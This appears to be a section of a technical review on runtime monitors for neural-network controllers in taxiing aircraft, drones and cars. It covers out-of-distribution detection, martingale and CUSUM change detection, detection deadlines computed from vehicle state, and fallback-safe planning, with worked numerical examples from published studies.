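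The monitor adds a safety margin to the estimated miss rate, and this margin shrinks as labelled OOD examples accumulate. Every input goes to the expert until the margin falls below 5%. In simulations, this took about 1,770 inputs when 20% of them were OOD and about 14,200 when 2.5% were. At 20 frames a second, that would take about 1.5 and 12 minutes respectively, even if the expert could label every frame instantly.

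If the kind of OOD input changes, old labels become misleading, so the monitor uses only a window of the most recent ones. In tests with simulated scores and with images, the monitor detected the change sooner with a smaller window but flagged more normal inputs. The published formula gives a margin of roughly 1.5 percentage points with the last 5,000 OOD examples and 1.1 points with the last 10,000, so the smaller window requires a stricter threshold even when nothing is changing. Vishwakarma and colleagues considered 10,000 a good compromise when the monitor restarts after each detected change.

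Once the monitor has enough labels, the 5% limit holds with high probability at all times, provided that inputs are independent and the distribution of OOD inputs does not change. The limit does not apply to false alarms. Video frames are not independent, and the labels arrive too slowly to speed up an alarm during a drive. An operator could still use the method to adjust a fleet's thresholds between drives.

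Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025), in *ASAT*, also retrain the novelty score on the labelled examples. In some image tests, the share of normal inputs accepted rose by more than 40% compared with adjusting the threshold alone. But after the OOD inputs changed, the retrained score at first missed more of them, because it was fitted to the old ones. Smaller windows again shortened this period but limited eventual accuracy. The proof covers a more cautious version than the one tested, and it too assumes that the OOD distribution stays the same. The tests used unfamiliar types of image, and Yamada and colleagues leave covariate shifts, such as added noise, to future work.

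## From 2020: studies of aircraft taxiing and flight

Several research groups have tested monitors for learned controllers on aircraft taxiing along a runway. A camera films the ground ahead, a neural network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line, and a conventional controller steers it back towards the line. Taxiing is slower and simpler than flight, but if the network misjudges the distance, the controller can still steer the aircraft off the runway.

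Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, avoid the problem of correlated frames by using only one image, chosen at random, from each taxi run. A run in their simulations has about 30 images. If neighbouring novelty scores had a correlation of 0.9, as in the earlier example, all 30 together would provide about as much evidence about the mean as 2.3 independent images. Discarding 29 of them therefore loses little evidence, but the monitor has to wait for another complete run before its next observation.

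### Guessing which image is newer

The monitor works as follows.

1. Before deployment, the designer sets aside a random sample of the recorded images. A neural network trains on pairs drawn from the rest, one from early in the recording period and one from later, and learns to pick the newer image.
2. After each new run, the monitor pairs the new image with one from the held-back sample, and the network guesses which is newer.
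3. The monitor updates a running total, which rises after a correct guess and falls after a wrong one.
4. The new image joins the recent training images and the network trains a little more, so that it can learn to recognise a kind of shift that was missing from the original data.

If nothing has changed, the images are exchangeable and the network can do no better than a coin toss, however well it has trained. The monitor bets that the network will be right. With S correct guesses in n runs, the total is

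M_n = e^S / ((1 + e)/2)ⁿ.

A correct guess multiplies the total by 2e/(1 + e), about 1.46, and a wrong guess multiplies it by 2/(1 + e), about 0.54. The two factors average 1, so the total is a martingale as long as every guess has an even chance of being right. The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches 100, which by Doob's bound limits the probability of a false alarm to 1%.

This bound would not hold if several images came from the same run, for the same reason that a single billboard could set off the earlier martingale. If a fuel truck were parked beside the runway, the network would soon learn that a picture with the truck is the newer one, and 13 correct guesses in a row are enough to raise an alarm.

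The proof also requires each guess to be independent of the earlier ones, which is only approximately true. The day-to-night test has 213 held-back images, so a long sequence of runs must reuse some of them, and guesses that share an image are dependent. The effect is probably small, since the total grows in the long run only if more than 62% of guesses are correct.

This method does not require the designer to choose a novelty score, a choice that made a large difference in Vovk, Petej and colleagues' tests on wine. The network can use any visible difference between old and new images, including harmless ones. A repainted hangar could eventually trigger an alarm even if hangars do not affect the steering network's output.

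### A minimum delay of 13 runs

The size of the bet puts a floor under the detection delay. If every guess is correct, the total reaches 95 after 12 runs and 140 after 13, so the alarm cannot come before the thirteenth run. With w wrong guesses, the number of runs must be at least

(log 100 + w) / log(2e/(1 + e)) = (4.61 + w) / 0.38.

Each wrong guess therefore adds about 2.6 runs, so the alarm can come only at run 13, 15, 18, 21 and so on. Cutting the permitted false-alarm probability from 1% to 0.1% would move the earliest possible alarm from run 13 to run 19.

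A designer could make larger bets by raising t, a setting in Luo and colleagues' general formula that is 1 in their experiments. With t = 2, the minimum falls to nine runs, but each wrong guess delays the alarm by about 3.5 runs. A fair bet on a coin toss can at most double the total, so a monitor that makes one such bet per run cannot keep the 1% bound and raise an alarm before the seventh run. Reaching 100 in seven runs would require staking almost the whole total each time, and a single wrong guess would wipe out nearly all the evidence.

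The minimum of 13 runs applies only if the shift begins when the monitor starts. The total has no restarts, so it shrinks during normal operation like the martingales described earlier. After 100 normal runs it has typically fallen to about 0.000006, and reaching 100 then takes 44 runs even with perfect guesses. This effect does not show up in Luo and colleagues' tests, because the shift begins at the start of monitoring or right after the first run. Page's restarts would keep the minimum at 13, but with a threshold of 100 they would guarantee only an average of at least 100 runs between false alarms.

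### Results from the flight simulator

For their main test, Luo and colleagues recorded 1,000 taxi runs in the X-Plane 11 flight simulator at different times of day, with varied weather and starting positions. They used the 639 runs between 8 am and 5 pm as the normal data. The monitor then received images from the other 361 runs, between 5 pm and 10 pm, in order, as the light faded.

They compared it with two conformal martingales, each with an alarm threshold of 100. One was Vovk, Petej and colleagues' method, using the distance to the nearest stored image as the novelty score. The other used the same distance, but measured it between features that a pre-trained neural network had extracted from the images.

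| | Recency prediction | Conformal martingale, whole images | Conformal martingale, network features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean delay, day to night | 14.45 runs | 161.18 runs | 37.44 runs |
| Missed shifts in 100 trials | 0 | 34 | 1 |
| Mean time of alarm | 5:12 pm | 7:25 pm | 5:30 pm |
| False alarms in 300 trials without a shift | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The mean of 14.45 runs is close to the minimum of 13 and corresponds to fewer than one wrong guess per trial on average, so a better network could hardly have shortened the delay for this shift. The training data probably helped. The network had already learned to tell earlier images from later ones in data running from morning to afternoon, and it could apply some of what it had learned about changing light to the evening images.

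In a second test, Luo and colleagues trained the monitor on images from a correctly mounted camera, recorded at random times of day and so without such a trend, and then switched to a camera knocked slightly askew. The mean delay was 21.8 runs, equivalent to three or four wrong guesses. The monitor detected the tilt in all 100 trials and raised no false alarms in 100 trials without it. Changing the network's design and training settings made little difference to the mean delay, which stayed between 13.4 and 17.1 runs for nightfall and between 19.3 and 25.1 for the tilted camera.

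The two false alarms in 300 trials came at runs 44 and 57. That rate, 0.67%, is within the 1% limit, but with so few events the true rate could also be about 2%. The claim that the rate stays within the limit therefore depends mainly on the proof.

Luo and colleagues also tested recency prediction on 15 kinds of distortion in small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. It was the fastest method on nine, and the martingale with network features was fastest on the other six. Recency prediction took 316 images to detect JPEG compression, which is hard to see in such small pictures, while the martingale took 36. A network that hasn't been trained to recognize compression has to learn to do so from the incoming images, one at a time.

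### Lead time measured in runs

Luo and colleagues ran a separate simulation to find out whether the nightfall alarm came in time. In it, TaxiNet, a neural network trained only on morning images, estimated the aircraft's distance from the centre line. From about 6:20 pm the aircraft consistently failed to taxi down the runway. The average alarm came 68 minutes before that, at 5:12 pm, but the slowest of the three monitors was 65 minutes too late.

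The researchers recorded the images for the monitors while a controller used the aircraft's true position to steer it. Otherwise, the aircraft might have left the runway, and the monitors might have detected that the camera was pointing at hangars instead of detecting the fading light.

The 68 minutes depend heavily on how busy the runway is. The simulated evening had 72 taxi runs an hour. To collect 13 observations between 5 pm and 6:20 pm, an operator needs about ten runs an hour. A fleet might provide that many, but one aircraft would not. A drone that taxis twice a day would take almost a week to collect 13 observations.

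The alarm also doesn't mean that the network is about to fail. Images from just after 5 pm look very similar to those from earlier in the day, and TaxiNet kept working in that light for another hour. Grounding the fleet at every alarm would lose that hour of operation, but an operator could use the warning to prepare a replacement.

Luo and colleagues also tested the method on a robot that imitates a spacecraft docking by floating almost without friction on a granite table. A neural network estimated the robot's position from camera images of a docking target. In each episode, the robot had 20 seconds to reach a box extending 10 cm either side of a point in front of the target. After 30 normal episodes, the researchers added one white strip to the target after each episode, to imitate paint chipping off. The monitor raised its alarm at episode 21, and the robot first failed at episode 30.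 Neither conformal martingale raised an alarm before the failure.

With the same bet size as in the formula, an alarm at episode 21 means 18 guesses were correct and three were wrong. The nine-episode lead time comes from a single sequence and depends on how fast the target deteriorated. If each docking had chipped off twice as much paint, the robot would have failed at about episode 15, and almost every guess would have had to be correct for the monitor to give any warning.

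### Monitoring across runs and within one run

Luo and colleagues state that their monitor should not trigger a safety intervention during a run. A single strange image may mean conditions have changed, or it may be a rare event under the same conditions. More images from the same run do little to show which, because they are correlated. On this view, evidence about the distribution has to come from separate runs, and the alarm should inform decisions about later deployments or software improvements.

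They also explain why an operator should not wait for performance to fall. A bolt can gradually loosen but still hold until it suddenly drops out. Likewise, other parts of a well-engineered system may compensate for a network's growing errors, hiding them until several problems occur together. A monitor on the inputs can warn the operator while every run still looks successful.

The argument is sound for questions about the distribution, but a monitor also has to determine, during a run, whether the aircraft's network can handle the images it is receiving. If fog suddenly appears in one run in 10,000, the distribution has not changed, but the aircraft may still leave the runway. CUSUM and the aviation tests described earlier can raise an alarm within a single run because they check for departures from normal readings, whether or not those departures continue on later runs.

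In the simulator, tilting the camera also made the TaxiNet-controlled aircraft run off the runway. An aircraft whose camera is knocked askew may therefore crash on its first run, at least 12 runs before the monitor could raise an alarm. Runs by other aircraft cannot help the monitor detect the tilt sooner if their cameras are still straight.

Monitoring a fleet can help when many aircraft meet the same change at once. Luo and colleagues point out that the monitor can count each vehicle as a separate episode, so even a rapid change in the environment might trigger an alarm in time, provided that it does not cause immediate failures. However, aircraft that taxi at the same airport on the same wet morning see the same weather, so their images are correlated, much like successive frames from one camera, and a spell of ordinary rain could cause a false alarm. The simulated runs avoid most of this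 problem because their weather varied, but real departures an hour apart usually have similar weather.

In flight, a hazard can develop far too quickly to detect by comparing one run with another. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe an F-16 whose student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than 10 seconds. A human failure caused this dive, not an unfamiliar image, but a monitor would have just as little time if a learned controller put an aircraft into a similar dive.

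### Checking the aircraft's position during the run

A demonstration at Collins Aerospace dealt with the same kind of failure as Luo and colleagues' nightfall test, but within one run. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes a taxiing aircraft whose neural network estimates the position of the centre line. Conventional algorithms check whether the aircraft is staying on the runway, using three sources:

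- The GPS monitor adds up velocity measurements to estimate the distance from the centre line.
- The computer-vision monitor looks for the painted line with ordinary edge and pattern detection. It takes over if GPS is unavailable or less accurate, and it can also correct the GPS position.
- The inertial monitor adds up acceleration measurements, starting from the best earlier estimate. The system uses it when the other two are unavailable.

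The system continually selects the monitor with the highest confidence and predicts where the aircraft will be. It then commands normal speed, a slower speed or a halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the neural network more time to improve its estimate. It also gives the monitor's uncertainty time to shrink, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway.

Slowing down can give the system more time to gather evidence. Suppose an aircraft taxis at 10 m/s on a heading 3 degrees off the centre line, with 5 m to spare at the side and brakes that slow it by 2 m/s every second. It has about 7 s before it must start braking to stay on the runway. At 5 m/s, with the same 5 m to spare, it has about 18 s. Because slowing down is a milder fallback than halting, the system can do it on weaker evidence.

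To provoke failures, the developers used poorly trained networks. They trained one on morning images and ran it at 4 pm, and trained another on afternoon images and ran it at noon. Both times, the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Cofer doesn't report detection times or the number of unnecessary stops, so the demonstration supports the design but doesn't show how much runway was left when the system intervened.

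OOD detection has only a secondary role in this system. A fourth monitor checks whether the network's input resembles its training data, and the system uses the result to decide when to resume normal operation after slowing or stopping. A late decision wastes time on the runway, but the aircraft is already moving slowly or standing still. This design is much easier to make safe than one in which the OOD detector must give a warning in time to avoid the hazard.

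This approach works because several independent instruments can measure the aircraft's distance from the centre line. Other vision tasks may lack such instruments. For example, a network that detects other aircraft in the sky might miss one that carries no transmitter, and GPS would not reveal the mistake. Cofer also asks whether engineers can always build monitors and backup systems that are easier to verify than the network itself.

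Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2023), in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, take a more statistical approach to taxiing by an unmanned aircraft. They treat the neural network as a sensor, quantify how much confidence to place in it, and suggest that an aircraft could switch to a backup configuration based on that confidence. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes similar calculations of uncertainty about specified properties, made while the system runs and meant to inform a safety observer crew.

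### European guidance on the operating domain

Developers of such systems need to know which conditions a regulator will expect them to monitor. Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) relies on the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) sets out to define ODDs rigorously for aviation. Kaakai and colleagues note that developers of self-driving cars usually build their ODDs from driving scenarios.

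Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, interpret certification guidance as requiring supervision of environmental conditions during operation, including a check that these conditions match the training distribution. Their examples of possible limits include altitude, lighting, rain, snow, fog and time of day, such as 10 am to 2 pm.

Checking a listed condition can be almost immediate. The time of day, for example, can be read from a clock without gathering evidence over several runs and without false alarms. In Luo and colleagues' nightfall test, a rule limiting TaxiNet to the morning hours of its training images would have stopped its use at noon, more than six hours before it began to fail, but would also have prevented its use during an afternoon in which it still worked. No such rule would have caught the tilted camera or the chipped docking target, conditions a designer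 may not think to list.

Conditions inside the ODD can also be unfamiliar to the network. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a rare traffic sign that belongs to a car's intended domain but appears in only a few training images. Every listed condition is then within its limits, so only a monitor that examines the image itself could detect the problem. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), EASA's guidelines address this at the design stage by requiring developers to demonstrate complete coverage of the ODD. Training data that cover more of the domain reduce the reliance on detecting gaps during a flight.

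EASA's rules were still unfinished in September 2026. The agency published its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, and the comment period closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that responses to the comments were still pending. A second proposal is to adapt the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

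In June 2026 EASA also released a draft of its latest concept paper on AI, with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). When nobody is on board to notice a strange steering command and take over, the aircraft has to detect the problem itself.

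In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask how operators will detect and manage data drift, falling performance and unexpected behaviour after deployment. The paper gives no time limit, whereas the satellite-navigation example has a six-second time-to-alert. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA's framework sets high-level objectives but gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about a system's operation into requirements for its learned parts.

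The two kinds of monitoring need different time limits. A fleet operator checking for a camera that deteriorates over months could reasonably allow 13 runs or several days. For an aircraft drifting towards the edge of the runway, the limit has to be in seconds.

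## From 2021: detection deadlines computed from the vehicle's state

An aircraft in the middle of a wide runway is further from danger than one close to the edge, so its monitor can wait longer for evidence. In 2021, Akowuah and Kong, in *Real-Time Adaptive Sensor Attack Detection in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, argued that designers should not minimise detection delay everywhere. A monitor that raises an alarm at every step has the shortest possible delay but is useless. When the vehicle is far from danger, a longer delay does no harm and reduces false alarms, but close to danger it is worth accepting some false alarms to get an earlier warning.

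In *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments*, Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues (2016) had already varied a detector's threshold according to how much damage an undetected problem would do. They studied a water network, where that damage is greater when demand is high. Their algorithm minimises the sum of losses from false alarms, damage done before detection, and a penalty for each threshold change. A water company can plan its thresholds around known hours of high demand, but the timing of obstacles on the road isn't known in advance, so a car has to compute its deadline on board.

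Most work on such deadlines concerns corrupted sensor readings rather than unfamiliar scenes. The monitors predict each reading from earlier ones and check the residual, as Willsky and Jones did for aircraft.

### Matching the delay to the deadline

Akowuah and Kong use a version of CUSUM with an adjustable drift λ, the amount it subtracts at each step:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + |r_t| − λ),

where r_t is the residual. A smaller λ lets the sum grow faster, which shortens the delay but causes more false alarms. The monitor estimates the deadline and then consults a table, measured in advance, for a value of λ that meets it.

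They tested this on 2.5 hours of recordings from a passenger car, with 20 readings a second and six kinds of artificial error. Raising λ from 0.2 to 0.8 lengthened the delay from 0.3 to 1.4 s for one kind of error, from 1.57 to 2.56 s for a gradually growing error, and from 0.42 to 4.63 s for another. The delay thus depends on the kind of error as well as on λ, and the table is reliable only for errors like those used to build it. The measured delay of 1.57 s for the gradual error at a λ of 0.2 also conflicts with a separate example, in which a λ of up to 0.25 detects that error within 1 s.

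Akowuah and Kong estimate the deadline by finding the fastest change of each sensor in the recordings and calculating how soon the reading could become unsafe at that rate. However, their published formula multiplies the current reading by the change instead of adding it. If a car's speed can rise by at most 0.5 km/h per step, a car at 100 km/h could reach 100.5 km/h one step later, but the formula gives 150 km/h. Such deadlines would be far too short at high speeds and would cause false alarms.

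### Zhang's reachability calculation

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Window-Based Sensor Attack Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems*, compute the deadline from a model of how the vehicle moves:

x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + v_t.

Here x is the vehicle's state, such as its position and speed, u is the controller's command, and v is a disturbance of limited size. The matrices A and B describe how the current state and command affect the next state. At each step, the monitor does the following.

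1. It takes the last trusted state, which is the newest estimate to have left the detection window without an alarm.
2. It works out every state that the vehicle could reach one step later, for any command the motors can carry out and any disturbance within the limit. The exact set is expensive to compute, so the monitor uses a box large enough to contain it.
3. It repeats this for later steps until the box touches the unsafe set, the states that the vehicle must avoid. The last step before contact is the detection deadline.
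4. It sets the window to that number of readings, up to a fixed maximum, and raises an alarm if the average size of the residuals in the window exceeds a threshold.

For a state with only one variable, the edges of the box after k steps are

aᵏx₀ + Σ aⁱbc ± Σ (|aⁱb|q + |aⁱ|ε), summed over i = 0, …, k − 1,

where x₀ is the trusted state, a and b are the one-variable versions of A and B, the commands range from c − q to c + q, and ε is the largest disturbance.

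Suppose x is a slow delivery car's distance from a wall. The controller can command any speed from 0 to 10 m/s towards the wall, 20 times a second, and disturbances can shift the car by up to 0.1 m per step. Then a = 1, b = −0.05, c = q = 5 and ε = 0.1, and after k steps the car could be as close as x₀ − 0.6k metres. The designer counts any distance of 10 m or less as unsafe, to leave room for braking. From a trusted distance of 40 m, the box touches 10 m at step 50, so the deadline is 49 steps, or 2.45 s. From 16 m, it touches at step 10, so the deadline is nine steps, or 0.45 s.

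The calculation assumes that the car may head for the wall at full speed the whole time. The car rarely does this in ordinary driving, so the true deadline is usually later.

If another car suddenly pulls in front, the window may have to shrink from 49 readings to nine in one step. The other 40 readings would then leave the window before the shorter, more sensitive test had checked them. Zhang and colleagues therefore also run the nine-reading test at each earlier position that covers them, which here takes 41 extra tests. When the window grows, no reading goes unchecked, so no extra tests are needed.

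### A fixed threshold on a changing window

Zhang and colleagues change the window's length but not the threshold, which makes short windows prone to false alarms. Suppose the residuals are independent and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold on their average is 0.6. (This example uses signed residuals for simplicity, whereas the published method averages their absolute values.) A normal 49-reading window exceeds the threshold about once in 75,000 windows, and a normal nine-reading window about once in 28. The 41 extra tests would produce 1.5 false alarms on average, which would tend to cluster.

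With the short window, the monitor may also miss a real change. If the average residual rises by one standard deviation, 12% of nine-reading windows taken entirely after the change stay below the threshold. If it rises by half a standard deviation, 62% do. Raising the threshold to 1.4 would make false alarms as rare with nine readings as they were with 49, but the monitor would then miss the one-standard-deviation rise in 88% of such windows.

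Zhang and colleagues state that the window length is the maximum detection delay. This follows from their assumption that every reading older than the window is sound. The window guarantees that the monitor examines the changed readings before the deadline, but whether it detects the change depends on the threshold and on how large the change is.

A window can also be too long. In a simulation of an aircraft's pitch control, Zhang and colleagues corrupted the readings for 15 steps, or 0.3 s. They report no missed detections with a 35-step window and three in 100 runs with a 40-step window, because a long window dilutes a short disturbance with normal readings. They chose 40 steps as the maximum window length. *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (2025) describes a similar problem with a different test, in which a long window also requires a much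 higher threshold and can significantly delay detection.

### Results in simulators and on a model car

Zhang and colleagues compared their adaptive window with a fixed one in five simulators. In each simulator, they did 100 runs for each of three kinds of corrupted reading. The table combines the three kinds, so every entry is out of 300 runs.

| Simulator | Missed deadlines, adaptive | Missed deadlines, fixed | Too many false alarms, adaptive | Too many false alarms, fixed |
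|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft pitch | 0 | 293 | 110 | 52 |
| Turning vehicle | 86 | 170 | 124 | 8 |
| Electrical circuit | 0 | 230 | 71 | 52 |
| Electric motor | 3 | 194 | 88 | 53 |
| Quadrotor drone | 7 | 245 | 85 | 59 |

Overall, the adaptive window missed 6% of the deadlines and the fixed window 75%. The share of runs with too many false alarms rose from 15% to 32%. The adaptive window did much worse on one kind of corruption in the turning vehicle, missing 76 of 100 deadlines. Zhang and colleagues attribute missed deadlines to corrupted readings that hardly affect the system, but the case they cite had only three misses.

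The limit for "too many" false alarms was probably generous. In the test of window lengths, a run failed only if its false-alarm rate exceeded 10%. If the same limit applied here, a run at 50 simulator steps a second could average five false alarms a second and still pass.

They also tried the method on a small remote-controlled car cruising at 4 m/s, with a safe range of 2 to 10 m/s. When its speed reading became 2.5 m/s too high, the adaptive monitor raised an alarm at the first wrong reading. A monitor with a fixed window of 30 readings raised one only after the car's true speed had left the safe range.

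Judging by the published model of the car, this success depended on an extremely short window. The first wrong reading produces a residual of 2.5 m/s, but the next prediction starts from that wrong reading, so later residuals are only about 0.4 m/s. The threshold is equivalent to 1.4 m/s. Ignoring noise, even a three-reading window would average only 1.1 m/s and raise no alarm. The real car cannot have followed the model exactly, since the 30-reading window did eventually raise an alarm, but the example shows how averaging over a window can hide a large error.

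The car was cruising steadily, so its deadline was probably just as short before the reading went wrong. When the deadline stays that short for the whole drive, the monitor only compares each reading with a threshold, and adapting has no benefit.

### From corrupted readings to unfamiliar scenes

The deadline calculation also applies to unfamiliar scenes because it allows for any command within the vehicle's limits. The deadline is the same whether the dangerous command results from a corrupted sensor or a neural network that errs in rain.

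The trusted state is harder to carry over because Zhang and colleagues assume that sensors measure every part of the state. In Cai and Koutsoukos's braking simulation, a neural network estimated the car's distance from the obstacle, and rain made that estimate wrong. If the monitor misses the early rain, the wrong distance leaves the window and becomes the trusted state. Suppose the delivery car's trusted distance is 40 m when the true distance is 29 m, an error about as large as the one in that simulation. The computed deadline would be 49 steps instead of 31, and an alarm could come 0.9 s too late. A separate distance sensor, such as radar, would avoid this problem.

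The reachable box is also valid only if the vehicle model is valid. A linear model can describe a car well at one speed on a dry road, but it fails when the tyres start to slide. Heavy rain can therefore degrade the camera's images and invalidate the deadline at the same time.

In *Variable Window and Deadline-Aware Sensor Attack Detector for Automotive CPS*, Akowuah, Fletcher and Kong forecast the sensor readings from recorded data, so they don't need a physical model. The deadline is the time at which the forecast enters the unsafe set, and they look up a window length that meets it. In one test on real car data, the error began at 10 s and the deadline was 16 s. The fixed window raised its alarm at 17.5 s, while the variable window could raise one before the deadline. However, the method forecasts only one likely future. If the recordings contain only normal driving, the forecast may not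 include a sudden swerve caused by a controller error. Akowuah and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor may sometimes use a wrong deadline.

Even when the deadline is known, the monitor may also have too little evidence to meet it. The novelty scores of successive camera frames are correlated, so a nine-frame window may hold little more evidence than a single frame.

### Leaving time to recover

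An alarm just before the vehicle enters the unsafe set is too late if the fallback needs time to work. In the delivery-car example, the 10 m margin allows for braking, but for more complicated manoeuvres the time needed depends on the vehicle's state. In *Recovery-Guaranteed Sensor Attack Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Xu, Chen and colleagues therefore calculate whether the vehicle could still recover, meaning that some sequence of commands would bring it back to a target region while keeping it out of the unsafe set.

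The monitor checks whether recovery would still be possible at each of the next K steps. If not, it lowers the alarm threshold. If there is time to spare, it raises the threshold to reduce false alarms.

Lowering the threshold makes recovery easier to guarantee because it limits undetected errors. If the residuals have stayed below a low threshold, the true state must be close to the estimated one, so the recovery plan has to work for a smaller range of possible states. This range still grows with time, so every few steps the monitor re-estimates an earlier state from recorded data. That calculation assumes the smallest number of wrong sensors that could explain the data.

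Xu and colleagues simulated nine cases with 100 runs each and counted the runs in which recovery did not remain possible throughout the three steps (0.12 s) just before the alarm. This never happened with their method, but it happened in 59 to 95 runs per case with a fixed window and in 37 to 77 with CUSUM. Their method's false-alarm rates were 1.2 to 8.3%, compared with 3.6 to 17.2% for the fixed window and 2.6 to 16.1% for CUSUM. In two of the three aircraft cases, though, it had more false alarms than either.

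False alarms rose steeply when recovery became harder. In a simulated platoon of four vehicles, the false alarm rate was 0.63% with the standard settings and 53.1% with twice the noise and a target region half as wide. The harder settings leave the vehicles so little room for error that the monitor has to raise alarms even for ordinary noise.

Xu and colleagues also drove a small four-wheeled vehicle around a circular track at 0.3 m/s. With the recovery-aware monitor, the vehicle returned safely to its path after a sensor went wrong. With a fixed window, the alarm came while the vehicle was still on the track, but the vehicle hit an obstacle while trying to recover. Both monitors would have passed a test that checked only whether the alarm came before the vehicle left the track.

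The assumption that few sensors are wrong holds for a car with a single broken instrument, but it may not hold when a neural network estimates position, heading and distance from the same camera image, because one unfamiliar scene can make all three estimates wrong at once.

### The probability of meeting a deadline

A deadline of d observations is useful only if the designer can estimate how often the alarm will miss it. *OT-DETECT* (Das and Ganguly, 2026) bounds that probability for a CUSUM detector. The designer supplies samples from before and after the change, and does not need to know the exact distributions. The method considers all distributions within a chosen distance of each sample, and finds the normal and the changed distribution that are hardest to tell apart. CUSUM then adds up the logarithm of their ratio, smoothed so that it also works for new readings.

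Let X be the score that CUSUM adds for each observation and h its alarm threshold. To keep the probability of a false alarm in T observations below α, and the probability of missing the deadline below β, it is enough that

√(8V log(2/α)) ≤ h ≤ (dc − log(1/β))/θ.

V is the sum of limits on the random variation of the T scores. After the change, the average of e^(−θX), given all earlier observations, must be at most e^(−c), where the positive numbers θ and c describe how reliably the score rises. Before the change, the score must not tend to rise. If these conditions hold, the observations do not have to be independent, which is an advantage for vehicle data.

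If the lower limit on h exceeds the upper limit, no threshold provides both guarantees. A weak change has a small c, which reduces the upper limit, so the designer needs a longer deadline, a better signal or more tolerance for errors.

The guarantee is conservative. With ten independent Gaussian observations a second and a shift of one standard deviation, as in the earlier CUSUM examples, and both error probabilities limited to 1%, the formula requires a threshold of at least 65 for a ten-second drive. The deadline is then about 220 observations, or 22 s. For an hour's drive, the deadline is about 2,800 observations, or nearly five minutes. If the designer knows both distributions, the martingale argument for CUSUM gives a threshold of 15 for the hour, and about 87 observations, or 8.7 s, are enough.

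The difference is large because Das and Ganguly's bound requires only that normal scores do not rise on average, and does not use their tendency to fall. In their own tests, Das and Ganguly set the threshold by simulation instead.

Those tests used a simulated system of four water tanks. For a strong change, raising the threshold from 10 to 50 lengthened the average delay from 2.3 to 7.9 steps, and the share of runs with an early false alarm fell from 10% to zero in 150 runs. For a weak change, the same increase lengthened the delay from 46 to 279 steps. The method also needs examples of changed data, which are rarely available for unfamiliar scenes. The main experiments used 100 of them.

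### Driving so that a fallback stays available

When no threshold meets the deadline, the vehicle can sometimes extend the deadline by moving more cautiously, as Cofer's taxiing aircraft did by slowing down. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, build this into the vehicle's planner. Model predictive control (MPC) plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first action, and then plans again. Their version makes two plans at every step:

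- The normal plan pursues the vehicle's goal using the neural network's estimates.
- The fallback plan uses only measurements that remain reliable if the network fails. It must end in a recovery set, a group of states in which the vehicle can stay safe without the network, such as a drone standing in a field.

Both plans begin with the same action, so if an alarm comes at the next step, the vehicle can continue with the fallback plan it has already computed.

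In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road where it was not allowed to land. It slowed down before the road and crossed only after it had found a fallback plan that ended on the far side. A drone whose planner looked for a fallback only after the drone's vision failed had to land on the road. The drone simulations used a perfect monitor, so they tested planning but not detection.

The safety proof requires an alarm no later than the first step at which the network's error exceeds a chosen tolerance, so a monitor that needs evidence from several frames must gather it while the error is still small. Gradually increasing rain may allow time for this, but Sinha and colleagues also show a case that doesn't. In 20 simulated taxi runs, rain began after 20 s, the network's estimates became unreliable immediately, and the aircraft left the runway every time. A larger tolerance would give the monitor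 more time in gradual rain, but the planner would then have to keep the vehicle further from every hazard.

Sinha and colleagues set the alarm threshold using trial runs in which the network fails. They record the novelty score at the first excessive error in each run, and take only one score per run because frames within a run are correlated. They then set the threshold low enough that the alarm would have caught nearly all of these failures. With n recorded failures and a chosen miss rate δ, the probability of missing a new failure is at most δ + 1/(n + 1), provided that the new failure comes from the same distribution. A bound of 1% therefore requires at least 100 recorded failures. The bound covers only missed alarms, so a monitor whose novelty score poorly distinguishes failures from normal driving still meets it, but raises many false alarms.

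### Waiting for a language model

A fast monitor can detect that something is unusual, but a large model may need several seconds to decide whether it is dangerous. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) extends the planner to cover this wait. A small language model converts a description of each scene into a list of numbers, which the monitor compares with the lists for scenes from earlier safe operation. If it finds no similar scene, the monitor queries a large language model, which chooses between continuing and one of several fallbacks, such as landing in a field or a car park.

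The planner prepares a route to every available fallback, and all the routes share their first K steps, where K is the longest time the model may take to respond. The vehicle follows the shared part while it waits, so it can still reach every fallback when the response arrives. Keeping every fallback reachable usually makes the vehicle slow down. If the model chooses a fallback, the vehicle provably reaches it within the planning horizon plus one step, counted from the first warning.

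In 500 simulated drone deliveries, the drone reached the chosen fallback every time. An earlier planner that kept a fallback ready but ignored the language model's delay succeeded 23% of the time, and one that looked for a fallback only after the danger became apparent succeeded 15% of the time. The monitor and the language model were meant to work the same way with all three planners, so the difference came from how each planner used the waiting time.

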